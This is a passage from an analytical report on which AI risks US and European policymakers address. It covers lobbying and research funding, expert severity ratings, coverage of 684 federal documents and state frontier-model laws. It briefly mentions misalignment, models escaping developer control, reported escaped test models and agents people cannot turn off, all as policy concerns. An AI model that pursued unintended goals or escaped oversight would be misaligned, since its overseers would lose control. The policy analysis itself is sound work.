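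Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control the information regulators receive.

Their result doesn't rule out influence by other routes. A company that can meet officials in private may not need to fill a public comment with references. Agencies can also cite a comment without acting on it. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. More importantly, commenters respond to a subject an agency has already chosen, so the study is better evidence about the content of rules than about which risks reach the agenda.

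### What governments spend on AI

Government research money could make up for some of the bias towards profitable subjects, since agencies don't need to sell a product. Stanford HAI estimates that US agencies committed about $20.4 billion to AI between 2013 and 2024. Of this, $15.9 billion was in grants, $3.9 billion in contracts and about $650 million in "other transaction agreements", a more flexible kind of contract. The total for 2024 was nearly $5.9 billion.

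| Agency | Share of AI grants in 2024 ($5.05 billion) | Share of AI contracts and other agreements in 2024 ($0.81 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 41.6% | 3.6% |
| National Science Foundation | 37.6% | Not listed separately |
| Energy | 6.2% | Not listed separately |
| Commerce | 5.3% | Not listed separately |
| Defense | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Treasury | Not listed separately | 7.2% |
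| Veterans Affairs | Not listed separately | 5.1% |

Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation (NSF) together provided about $4 billion in grants, more than two thirds of all the money. The Defense Department dominated contracts, but its combined total was only about $0.7 billion.

These figures measure spending on AI, most of which probably pays for building or using it. Stanford HAI sorts the awards by agency, not purpose, so its data can't show how much went to any particular risk. A health grant might pay for software that reads scans, or for a study of why such software fails for some patients. Researchers could estimate the spending on each risk by sorting the grant summaries that the NSF and the National Institutes of Health publish, as Hung and colleagues sorted laws and bills by risk.

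Annual federal spending on AI research more than tripled from about $1.2 billion in 2020 to $4 billion in 2022, then rose another 46% by 2024. ChatGPT was released in late November 2022, too late to explain the fastest growth. Lobbying, by contrast, grew mostly after ChatGPT. Federal research funding can evidently grow before a chatbot becomes popular, although some of the increase may come from scientists describing more of their work as AI.

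Payments to outside lobbying firms in 2025 equaled about 2% of what agencies had committed to AI the year before. But lobbyists usually work on specific bills, while a grant for medical software may have no bearing on regulation. The size of the two totals is therefore a poor guide to how much each kind of spending influences policy attention.

British figures are not directly comparable. Stanford HAI reports $1.6 billion in public AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, but that total leaves out grants and often counts a contract's maximum value instead of the amount spent.

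### Government institutes and private donors

Two government bodies work more directly on projected risks. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Both were called AI safety institutes until 2025. The AI Index data capture only part of their work, because the data cover awards to outside organisations and not government salaries. Even an institute's total budget would be hard to divide by risk, because the same people and computers can test for several.

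Some risks are also easier to test than others. An institute can check whether a model gives useful advice about a virus, but it can't reproduce the concentration of economic or political power in a laboratory. These institutes sell nothing, but they depend partly on companies for early access to new models.

Private donors have more freedom to choose which risks to fund. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It looks for problems that other funders neglect, so its grants should partly offset the influence of commercial money. The two kinds of money are not fully separate, though, since Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

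Donors can influence policy attention as well as research. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics worried that this would steer officials towards speculative dangers and away from present harms. Fellows could plausibly bring a donor's priorities into a legislator's agenda, though their presence in an office doesn't show that this happened. Donors can also fund research jointly with government, as Open Philanthropy and the NSF did in 2023 with a programme on the safety of systems that learn from data.

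### Risks with no customers and no organised victims

Olson's theory would predict that policymakers neglect biological misuse, power concentration and deskilling, because none of these risks has a small group of victims who can organise. But biological misuse has received far more official attention than the theory would predict. Senators heard warnings about it in July 2023, and government institutes test for it.

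Research money may partly explain the attention to biological misuse, since donors and governments both pay for work on it. But governments also already employed people to prepare for biological attacks, testers can measure whether a model helps with one, and AI companies are willing to discuss the danger. Power concentration has fewer of these advantages. Donors have not ignored it, since the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, offered grants in 2024 for work against AI-driven concentration of power. But competition regulators deal with only the economic part of the problem, and the companies with the most money for lobbying are the ones that might gain power. Deskilling happens slowly, and the people it affects may not notice.

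Philanthropy therefore seems to offset neglect best when officials can act on the research in familiar ways. It may also pass on expert opinion more than it independently draws attention to risks, because donors consult many of the same experts who warn governments.

The best test would be a sudden change in funding while expert opinion stayed the same. Something like this happened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founders had financed a large fund for AI safety, pandemic prevention and similar causes, and the grants stopped almost immediately for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. But ChatGPT came out the same month, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the lost funding from the effect of the new product.

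## Do government documents cover the risks that experts rate highest?

To call a risk neglected, we need some measure of how serious it is. Expert ratings are the best available measure, though a rough one. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, and Hung and colleagues looked for the same 24 in federal documents, so we can compare severity and coverage for each risk.

### How the experts rated the risks

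Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, so the experts were anonymous to each other and saw the reasons for each other's answers between the three rounds. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. The researchers invited people from their own list, asked participants to suggest colleagues, contacted professional networks and let others nominate themselves. Of the 826 invitations they could track, 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds.

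The 24 risks come from an earlier project that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so up to 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 rated environmental harm.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

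| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
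| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

An expert's severity score for a risk is the average level, weighted by the points:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

Here $k$ is the level and $p_k$ is the probability the expert gives it. An expert who is certain of severe harm gives the risk a score of 4, and so does one who sees a 50% chance of substantial harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. Only the second expert sees any chance of catastrophe, so that probability is worth looking at separately.

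Experts answered for two scenarios. In the first, governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. In the second, they take practical, cost-effective steps. These were the five severest risks in the first scenario:

| Risk | Severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval | Chance with new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
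| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power concentration | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The first and third risks overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, while "dangerous capabilities" also includes accidents and systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count as either.

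The order within the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth. If we ranked the risks by the chance of catastrophe instead, false information would drop out of the top five. Misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, would rank above it at about 17%.

Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8%, and power concentration ranked second, at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity. The state laws on companion chatbots therefore match the experts' choices better than they match the severity scores.

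For most risks, the experts rated the responsibility of governments, regulators and standards bodies to act at 4 or 5 out of 5, about the same as their rating for developers of general-purpose AI. One participant objected that holding regulators responsible for AI risks was like holding judges responsible for crimes.

### How far to trust the percentages

The experts are probably more worried than AI specialists in general. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its risks and to volunteer for a long survey about them. Each participant also rated the risks closest to their own work. Finally, subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

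Participants in forecasting tournaments have given much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Much of this gap comes from definitions, since one tournament counted only events that killed around 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard by which estimates of 20% and 2% would count as consistent.

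In the survey, a risk could count as catastrophic through financial losses alone, which makes the threshold easier to reach than the word suggests. The instructions from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, told experts to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached. US transport officials value a prevented death at more than $13 million, so by their standard a million deaths would be over 100 times worse than a loss of $100 billion.

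Some experts thought AI had already reached that scale of loss. One wrote that AI-assisted scams cost over $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion in five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, that would count as catastrophic on this scale even if society as a whole became richer. The ratings therefore combine projected risks with harms from products already in use.

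It would also be wrong to add the risks together. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If these were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of reading because the outcomes are probably correlated. One disaster could involve dangerous capabilities, a race between developers and weak oversight at once.

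These problems affect the absolute numbers more than the order of the risks. If all the experts are twice as worried as they should be, the order stays the same. The order is less reliable if one group of specialists is more pessimistic than another, and the severity scores can't show whether this is the case because different people rated different risks.

### How a language model scored the documents

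Hung and colleagues used scores from a project in which a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated how well each AI document covered each risk. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk. A score of 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, in a few sentences at most, with no specific measures. A score of 3, which they call good coverage, requires detailed measures with clear procedures, usually at least a paragraph long. The document has to address the risk itself, so a bill that creates an oversight board doesn't cover governance failure unless it describes how oversight might fail.

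A risk's breadth of coverage is the share of the 684 documents that score 2 or 3 on it, and its depth is the share of those that score 3. The security of AI systems against attack has the greatest breadth, with 332 documents (48.5%). Only 73 of those set out detailed measures, so its depth is 22%. Exposure to toxic content has the greatest depth, at 44.7%, but that is 17 of only 38 documents.

A depth score doesn't show whether a measure would work. Hung and colleagues cite documents that direct agencies to plan for security vulnerabilities but include no method for assessing the results. They think officials may deliberately keep some coverage brief so that rules stay flexible, and may acknowledge other risks only symbolically, without doing anything enforceable about them.

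The scoring involved 16,416 judgments, one for each pair of document and risk. Before the full run, the project's researchers compared several models with human experts on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, uses spot checks to find mistakes and is still validating the scores systematically. At least one category is unreliable. In notes on an earlier version of the map, MIT warned against concluding that governance failure was among the most covered risks, because the model did not interpret that category well enough. Hung and colleagues still rank it as the second most mentioned risk, with 267 documents, so it is safer to ignore that number.

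The model's errors matter most for risks that few documents mention. If it wrongly found a risk in 1% of the documents that did not mention it, it would add about seven documents to that risk's count. Seven documents would hardly change the count for system security, but they would make up a third of the count for power concentration.

In Hung and colleagues' appendix, the entry for weapons and cyberattacks, one of the most severe risks, has the definition of fraud and scams, and vice versa. The definitions match the numbering in Saeri and colleagues' survey, so the names may be misplaced. Weapons and cyberattacks appear in 112 documents if the names are right, and in 160 if the definitions are right.

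### Severity compared with coverage

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe | Documents that mention it | Place among 24 risks by mentions | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 251 | 4th | 41 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 123 | 9th | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 112 or 160 | 10th or 7th | 48 or 62 |
| False information | 12.8% | 91 | 11th | 25 |
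| Power concentration | 18.0% | 21 | 21st | 1 |

Federal documents cover the risks that experts rate highest, but they don't favor them much. Four of the five severest risks are in the top half by mentions. When the two studies are combined, these five appear in an average of 120 documents each, compared with 107 for the other 19. For detailed measures, the averages are 31 and 34. With the higher figures for weapons and cyberattacks, the averages are 129 and 104 for mentions, and 34 and 33 for detailed measures.

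Even the count for competitive dynamics, the risk that a race will lead developers to release unsafe systems, may be too high. A language model could easily count a document that urges the United States to win the race with China as a mention of this risk, even though the document takes the opposite view of the competition. Only 16% of the documents that mention competitive dynamics contain detailed measures against the risk.

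The weak relationship between severity and coverage does not prove that officials disregard experts. The documents date from January 2020 to January 2026, so most came before the survey. The experts' first scenario also assumed that existing practices would continue. If rules on a risk were already working, experts should have rated it as less severe, and a well-covered risk would then score low because officials had paid attention to it. Privacy, with 184 documents, might be an example.

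After system security and governance failure, the risks mentioned most often are unreliable AI systems (261), competitive dynamics, loss of privacy and lack of transparency (163). Hung and colleagues suggest that risks get more coverage when they fit an established area of regulation. Officials had been writing rules on computer security and privacy for decades, and could extend them to AI without first agreeing on what the problem was. Kingdon's theory would predict the same, because solutions to these problems already existed.

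### National security and public administration

Government itself is the main subject of these documents. National security appears in 415 of the 684 documents (61%), and the rest of public administration in 392 (57%). These two sectors are covered in by far the greatest depth, at about 68% each. By contrast, arts and entertainment appears in 47 documents, and hotels, restaurants and similar services in 33.

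This counts against the claim that attention follows commercial products, since neither the armed forces nor government agencies are a consumer market. It also helps explain why reliability, security and explainability are near the top of the list, because an agency that buys AI needs to know whether the system has these qualities.

The evidence against the broader claim about use is weaker. Government agencies use AI too, and software in a welfare office is a deployed product. A federal document can also mention public administration only because it assigns an agency a task, even when it regulates a consumer product. Software publishers belong to the information sector, which appears in 310 documents (45%), so consumer chatbots may account for some of those.

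Congressional procedure probably inflates the figure for national security. Most of the enacted documents in AGORA are sections of the annual defense acts, and legislators often attach AI measures to these acts to get them passed. It is also easier for a president to tell federal agencies how to use AI than for Congress to tell private companies, which may be why public administration gets so much coverage.

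Expert estimates explain only half of the pattern. The experts rated national security, along with information and finance, among the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks. But they rated public administration as less vulnerable to most risks than other sectors.

### Finance and the gap between vulnerability and coverage

Finance has the largest mismatch in the opposite direction. Experts rated it extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet it appears in only 93 documents. Hung and colleagues measure the mismatch for each pair of risk and sector as

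$$AD = \frac{v - 1}{4} - \frac{n_{rs}}{n_r}$$

where $v$ is the experts' vulnerability rating from 1 to 5, $n_r$ is the number of documents that mention the risk, and $n_{rs}$ is the number that mention both the risk and the sector. The first term converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1. Experts gave finance a 5 for fraud and scams, which becomes 1, and 20% of the documents on that risk mention finance. The gap is therefore

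$$AD = 1 - 0.20 = 0.80$$

Hung and colleagues score each sector by squaring its 24 gaps, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This gives large gaps extra weight. For example, gaps of 0.8 and 0.2 have an average of 0.5 but a score of 0.58.

A second version of the measure includes depth. It replaces the share of documents with

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_{rs}}{n_r} \times (0.1 + 0.9D)}$$

where $D$ is the share of the documents mentioning both that have good coverage. The 0.1 keeps brief mentions from counting as nothing. If we use the overall depth for finance, 38.7%, as a stand-in, coverage comes to about 0.30 and the gap falls to 0.70. Finance and health care have the largest gaps on this version.

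The gap doesn't mean that finance lacks rules. It would be zero only if every document on fraud mentioned the sector, even a bill about fake phone calls from relatives, so Hung and colleagues use the scores only to rank sectors. Banks and insurers also operate under extensive general laws that AGORA leaves out. This example also involves one of the two risks with confused labels. If the 20% actually refers to weapons and cyberattacks, the small number of documents that mention banks is much less surprising.

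The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the expert survey and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues report that the bank had no influence on the results. The high rating for finance is plausible anyway, because criminals have obvious reasons to attack banks.

### The neglected risks

A risk is neglected if it gets far less attention than its expert ranking would suggest. The four least covered risks are power concentration, the devaluation of human effort, multi-agent risks and AI welfare. Only power concentration is clearly neglected, because it is the only one of the four in the experts' top five. Misalignment, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment get slightly more coverage, but experts thought each was more dangerous than most of the 24 risks.

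| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures | Experts' chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 38 | 10 | About 17% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 12% even with new safeguards |
| Inequality and unemployment | 36 | 7 | 11% even with new safeguards |
| Power concentration | 21 | 1 | 18% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 | At least 5% even with new safeguards |
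| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 | At least 5% even with new safeguards |
| AI welfare | 0 | 0 | Not comparable |

Other reviews found similar risks to be the least covered. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, an earlier analysis of over 950 documents in AGORA, also found the least coverage for AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort. It used the same language model, so it is not an independent check. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws, frameworks and similar instruments against a different list of 29 risks. The average score was 0.64 out of 3, and economic and social risks were almost entirely unaddressed.

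#### Power concentration

Hung and colleagues suggest that officials avoid this risk because it raises questions about who should benefit from AI, which people disagree about. Competitive dynamics appear in 251 documents even though no single product causes them, so the lack of a single responsible product probably doesn't explain why officials avoid this risk. A more likely reason is that a race with China fits the existing work of the national security agencies, while limiting the power of the largest AI companies would mean restraining the firms that officials hope will win the race.

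Part of the gap comes from which documents are counted. In September 2025, for example, a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini chatbot, as a remedy for its illegal monopoly in internet search. The judge relied on a competition law from 1890, so a count of AI documents would miss the case. Some experts had this kind of economic harm in mind. One described large companies using their control of computing power to drive new AI firms out of business. Another imagined a few companies selling data to a government that uses it for surveillance. Competition law could help with the first problem but was not designed for the second.

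#### Misalignment

Some experts doubted that AI pursuing its own goals was a real risk. One argued that any harm would come from human values in the model instead. Officials may have similar doubts, but that can't fully explain the lower coverage, because dangerous capabilities are also largely a projected risk and appear in more than three times as many documents. Human misuse of AI is easier to assign to an existing agency, because police, intelligence and public health officials already deal with people who want to build weapons, while no agency had a comparable responsibility for software with unintended goals. Tests that show misaligned behaviour are also fairly recent, so documents published up to January 2026 may not fully reflect them.

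#### Multi-agent risks

These risks arise when AI systems interact. For instance, pricing programs might learn to keep prices high together, or an error in one system might spread to others that rely on it. One expert in the survey feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and then be unable to turn them off.

The lack of products explains the thin coverage of multi-agent risks better than technical difficulty does, since AI agents that act for their users only became common in 2025 and 2026. Hung and colleagues attribute the thin coverage to technical difficulty and to uncertainty over who is accountable when agents cause harm, but dangerous capabilities are also technical, and 40 documents set out detailed measures against them. If policy attention follows use, mentions of multi-agent risks should increase quickly in documents from 2026 onwards. Few other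 neglected risks allow such a clear prediction.

Older law also covers part of the problem. In May 2010, trading programs helped cause a crash in which American share prices fell and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Regulators soon used securities law to introduce automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares, and these rules apply whether or not a trading program uses AI.

#### The devaluation of human effort

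AI-generated art, music and writing could leave people with less reason to value human skill, or to pay for it. Only 16 federal documents mention this risk, and none sets out detailed measures. A lack of deployed products can't explain the low coverage, because image and text generators have had huge numbers of users since 2022 and 2023. The harm was also well publicised, and Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly over AI.

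One reason is that people took the dispute to employers and the courts instead of policymakers. The writers' union won limits on AI in its contract with the studios, and authors and artists sued developers under copyright law. Those actions address lost income and unauthorised copying. It is harder to see what a law could do if the public simply cares less whether a person made something, and Kingdon would not expect officials to take up a problem without a workable solution.

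#### Jobs and the environment

Inequality and environmental harm have had far more news coverage than federal attention. The category containing both was the most common in the American news articles on AI harms that Allaham and colleagues studied. That gap is therefore evidence against the claim that federal attention follows the news, at least when coverage is steady rather than prompted by a sudden scandal.

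General law is again part of the explanation, since unemployment insurance doesn't depend on why someone lost a job and pollution limits apply to any power station. But these laws predate AI, and an expert who thinks AI could put millions of people out of work at once is unlikely to consider ordinary unemployment insurance enough. Timing may also matter, since even state legislators took up data center problems mostly in 2026, after the period Hung and colleagues studied.

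#### AI welfare

The possibility that some AI systems could have experiences, and so be harmed or have a claim to rights, is the only one of the 24 risks that none of the 684 documents mentions. We probably shouldn't call it neglected, because the survey didn't measure its severity properly. All ten kinds of harm on the scale were to people, property, institutions or the environment. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question, and Saeri and colleagues warn against treating the low scores as a judgment that the risk is unimportant.

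The simplest explanation for the lack of coverage is that nobody knows whether any AI system can be harmed. AI systems also can't vote, sue or testify about their own interests in a way that legislators would accept. Coverage is still lacking at the federal level despite heavy use of chatbots.

A few states have addressed the related question of whether AI can have rights, but only to rule them out. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Utah's law also denies it to animals, plants, land and bodies of water. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient, forbidding them to marry or own property, and keeping their owners and developers responsible for any harm they cause. These measures protect people from companies that might blame their software, but they don't provide for investigating whether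 an AI system could suffer.

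## When has AI policy acted before a product or a harm?

Cases in which officials seem to have acted early are the most useful for learning what prompted them to take up a risk, which counts of documents don't show. A rule that came before the product, as the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA did, is evidence against both the claim that policy attention follows use and the idea that officials always wait for a scandal. A rule that came after the product but before the harm is evidence against only the second.

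### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, but most of the proposal dealt with software already in use. It set requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, score borrowers or help decide who receives welfare benefits. Failures involving such systems were already publicly known. In 2018 the press reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring program that marked down women's CVs. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned because the tax authority, which used risk-scoring software, had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud.

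Other parts of the proposal were anticipatory. It banned social scoring by public authorities, a practice that Europeans associated with China and that hardly existed in Europe. It also required most chatbots to disclose that they were machines, when people encountered them mainly in customer service.

The EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. National governments began adding some that November, although their first draft mostly exempted the models' developers. A French draft went further in May 2022, and on December 6, 2022, the governments agreed on a version that included some duties. ChatGPT had come out six days earlier, too late to have prompted the rules. However, software developers had been building products on OpenAI's GPT-3 since 2020, so businesses were already using the technology, though most voters had never heard of it.

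The final duties date from 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The preamble's examples of such risk include models helping people with biological weapons and humans losing control of models, neither of which had caused a disaster.

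ChatGPT therefore probably explains why the EU wrote separate rules for these models, while experts' warnings explain some of what the rules contain. Commercial interests pushed against strict rules. France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation in November 2023, and the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had lobbied against strict duties. The shift towards large-scale risks that Kajava and colleagues found in EU discussion of AI fits this mixture of causes. The later ban on nudification apps was a more ordinary reaction to a scandal.

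### California's first attempt

Some American state legislators wrote bills almost entirely about catastrophe. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Millions of people were using frontier models by then, but the bill had little to do with anything that had happened to them. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines three main kinds of "critical harm":

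- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it

The bill covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train, along with some modified versions. Before starting to train one, developers would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

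Experts' warnings were prominent in the debate. The analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who feared that losing control of AI could end in human extinction. They also mentioned inequality and misinformation, so even this warning was partly about harms that had already begun.

Resistance grew as the bill came closer to becoming law. Bustamante reports that the state Senate first passed it 32 to 1. In August Wiener followed industry advice and removed the penalty for perjury and a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division. The Senate then approved the amended bill 30 to 9. Olson's theory would predict the growing resistance, since companies have more reason to fight a bill that is likely to pass.

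Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI in the previous 30 days. He objected that SB 1047 judged a model by its size and ignored whether anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting, and he argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He came close to saying that regulation should follow use.

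Newsom nevertheless agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he asked for an approach based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He also began his message by noting that California is home to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies. The message does not show whether he cared more about the evidence or about those companies.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

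Exactly a year after the veto, California enacted SB 53. No AI catastrophe had happened in the meantime. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature was concerned about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It cited recent advances in what models could do and a report on frontier AI that Newsom had commissioned from outside experts.

The legislature also noted that the major developers already published their own safety frameworks, though not consistently. SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to follow them. In Kingdon's terms, the companies had written much of the solution before the state adopted it.

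California passed SB 53 before the containment failures of 2026, and the law also applies to some models that aren't products. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks it has found in its internal use of frontier models.

New York acted similarly. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the March 2026 amendments removed the annual audit, the ban on releasing dangerous models and a section that protected whistleblowers.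 The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law goes further than the other two by requiring annual audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028, and a developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

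| Measure | Deaths and serious injuries, or damage | Deadline for reporting incidents | Annual outside audit | Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", or at least $500 million | 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | 15 days | No | No |
| RAISE Act, as first signed | At least 100 people, or at least $1 billion | 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
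| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | 72 hours | No | No |
| SB 315 | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | 72 hours | From 2028 | No |

All three enacted laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours.

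The bills lost most of the provisions that could have stopped a release and mainly kept a duty to publish plans and report problems. Early action seems easier when it demands little, and demanding little may be reasonable when nobody knows how large the risk is. But because these laws demand little, simply counting three laws on catastrophic risk overstates the evidence of policy attention.

Revenue also affects which companies the laws cover. New York first defined large developers by how much they spent on computing, then adopted California's test of more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded company with no product could therefore train a dangerous model without having to publish a safety framework, though it would still have to report critical incidents. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but a model could contribute to a deadly biological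 attack whether or not its developer had any revenue.

### How far the idea spread

Other states copied these laws or added to them. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists frontier-model bills in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. The Massachusetts bill reproduced California's text. Michigan's was closer to the original RAISE Act and required an outside auditor. The bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, and one Illinois bill, also required developers to publish plans for protecting children. Legislators in those four states combined a projected risk, catastrophe, with the most popular present concern, child safety, perhaps because a bill about catastrophe alone would have had fewer supporters.

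Auditing was already among the ideas in these early 2026 bills, so the later disclosures about Mythos and escaped test models can't have been the source of the idea. They may still have helped SB 315 pass. Engine, a group that represents startups, reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that OpenAI had opposed similar efforts but endorsed the Illinois bill. OpenAI described a few large states setting a standard that the rest of the market follows. A uniform state standard gives companies some of what they want from federal preemption.

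Connecticut also adopted rules for frontier developers in a broader law, SB 5. But only a few states have acted on frontier models, far fewer than have passed chatbot laws.

In September 2026 California returned to independent checks on AI with two new laws, which LaCasse (2026) describes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. SB 813 has the state designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models by 2028, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither requires the ability to shut models down, as SB 1047 would have.

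The state laws are the best evidence that expert estimates can influence legislation. They address weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities, which Saeri and colleagues' experts rated among the most severe risks. But they don't address power concentration, which the experts rated almost equally severe. Experts had also warned of catastrophic AI for years before ChatGPT, and states hadn't passed such laws. Legislators may have needed to see a popular product before they took the warnings seriously, even though the laws aren't about its ordinary use.

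### Claude Mythos Preview

The federal cases of 2026 are better tests of the product claim. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. On May 13, 35 House members (19 Republicans and 16 Democrats) wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported 32 signatories, so three may have joined later.

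The letter from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) repeats Anthropic's report that its model Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of those flaws were still unrepaired when Anthropic made the announcement. The members asked for a plan to handle the flood of reports, early access to such models for trusted defenders, and a briefing within 30 days.

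Beyond hacking, the members warned in their letter that general-purpose models may suddenly become much better at helping with biological weapons or at AI research, and asked for a process to detect such jumps. These were projected risks, but a demonstrated capability had prompted the members' attention to them. Some of the proposed solutions were older. The members cited two August 2025 papers by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, one on repairing software flaws and one on protecting advanced models from theft. This fits Kingdon's account of specialists who have proposals ready when a policy window opens.

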